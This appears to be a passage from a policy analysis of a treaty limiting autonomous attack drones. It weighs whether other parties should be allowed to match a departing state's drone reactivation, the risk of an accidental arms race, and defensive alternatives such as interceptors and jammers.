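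**Matching reactivation.** The treaty could let the other parties bring back as many drones as the departing state does. This would make leaving less attractive, and might persuade cautious governments to join because they could respond if another state left. But it works only if they keep drones in storage or a factory ready, and every state that does so also shortens its own reactivation time, making its neighbours more fearful.

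Matching a reactivation could also set off the arms race that the agreement was meant to prevent. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026) that without New START the United States and Russia could field hundreds more nuclear weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The danger of starting such a race by mistake is greater with drones, because inspections of a large depot would often raise false alarms.

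Negotiators could limit the danger of matching a reactivation by letting a state bring back its own drones only after the other side gives formal notice of exit or refuses to admit inspectors, or after a finding by the treaty body. They could also cap the response at the number of drones the other side has brought back, and require both sides to return their drones to storage together.

A neighbour may do better to respond with defences than to put its own autonomous attack drones back into service. Interceptor drones and jammers bought in advance could cut its response time from 60 days to closer to 10. The agreement's cap on interceptors would still have to apply, or the departing state could cite them as its reason for leaving.
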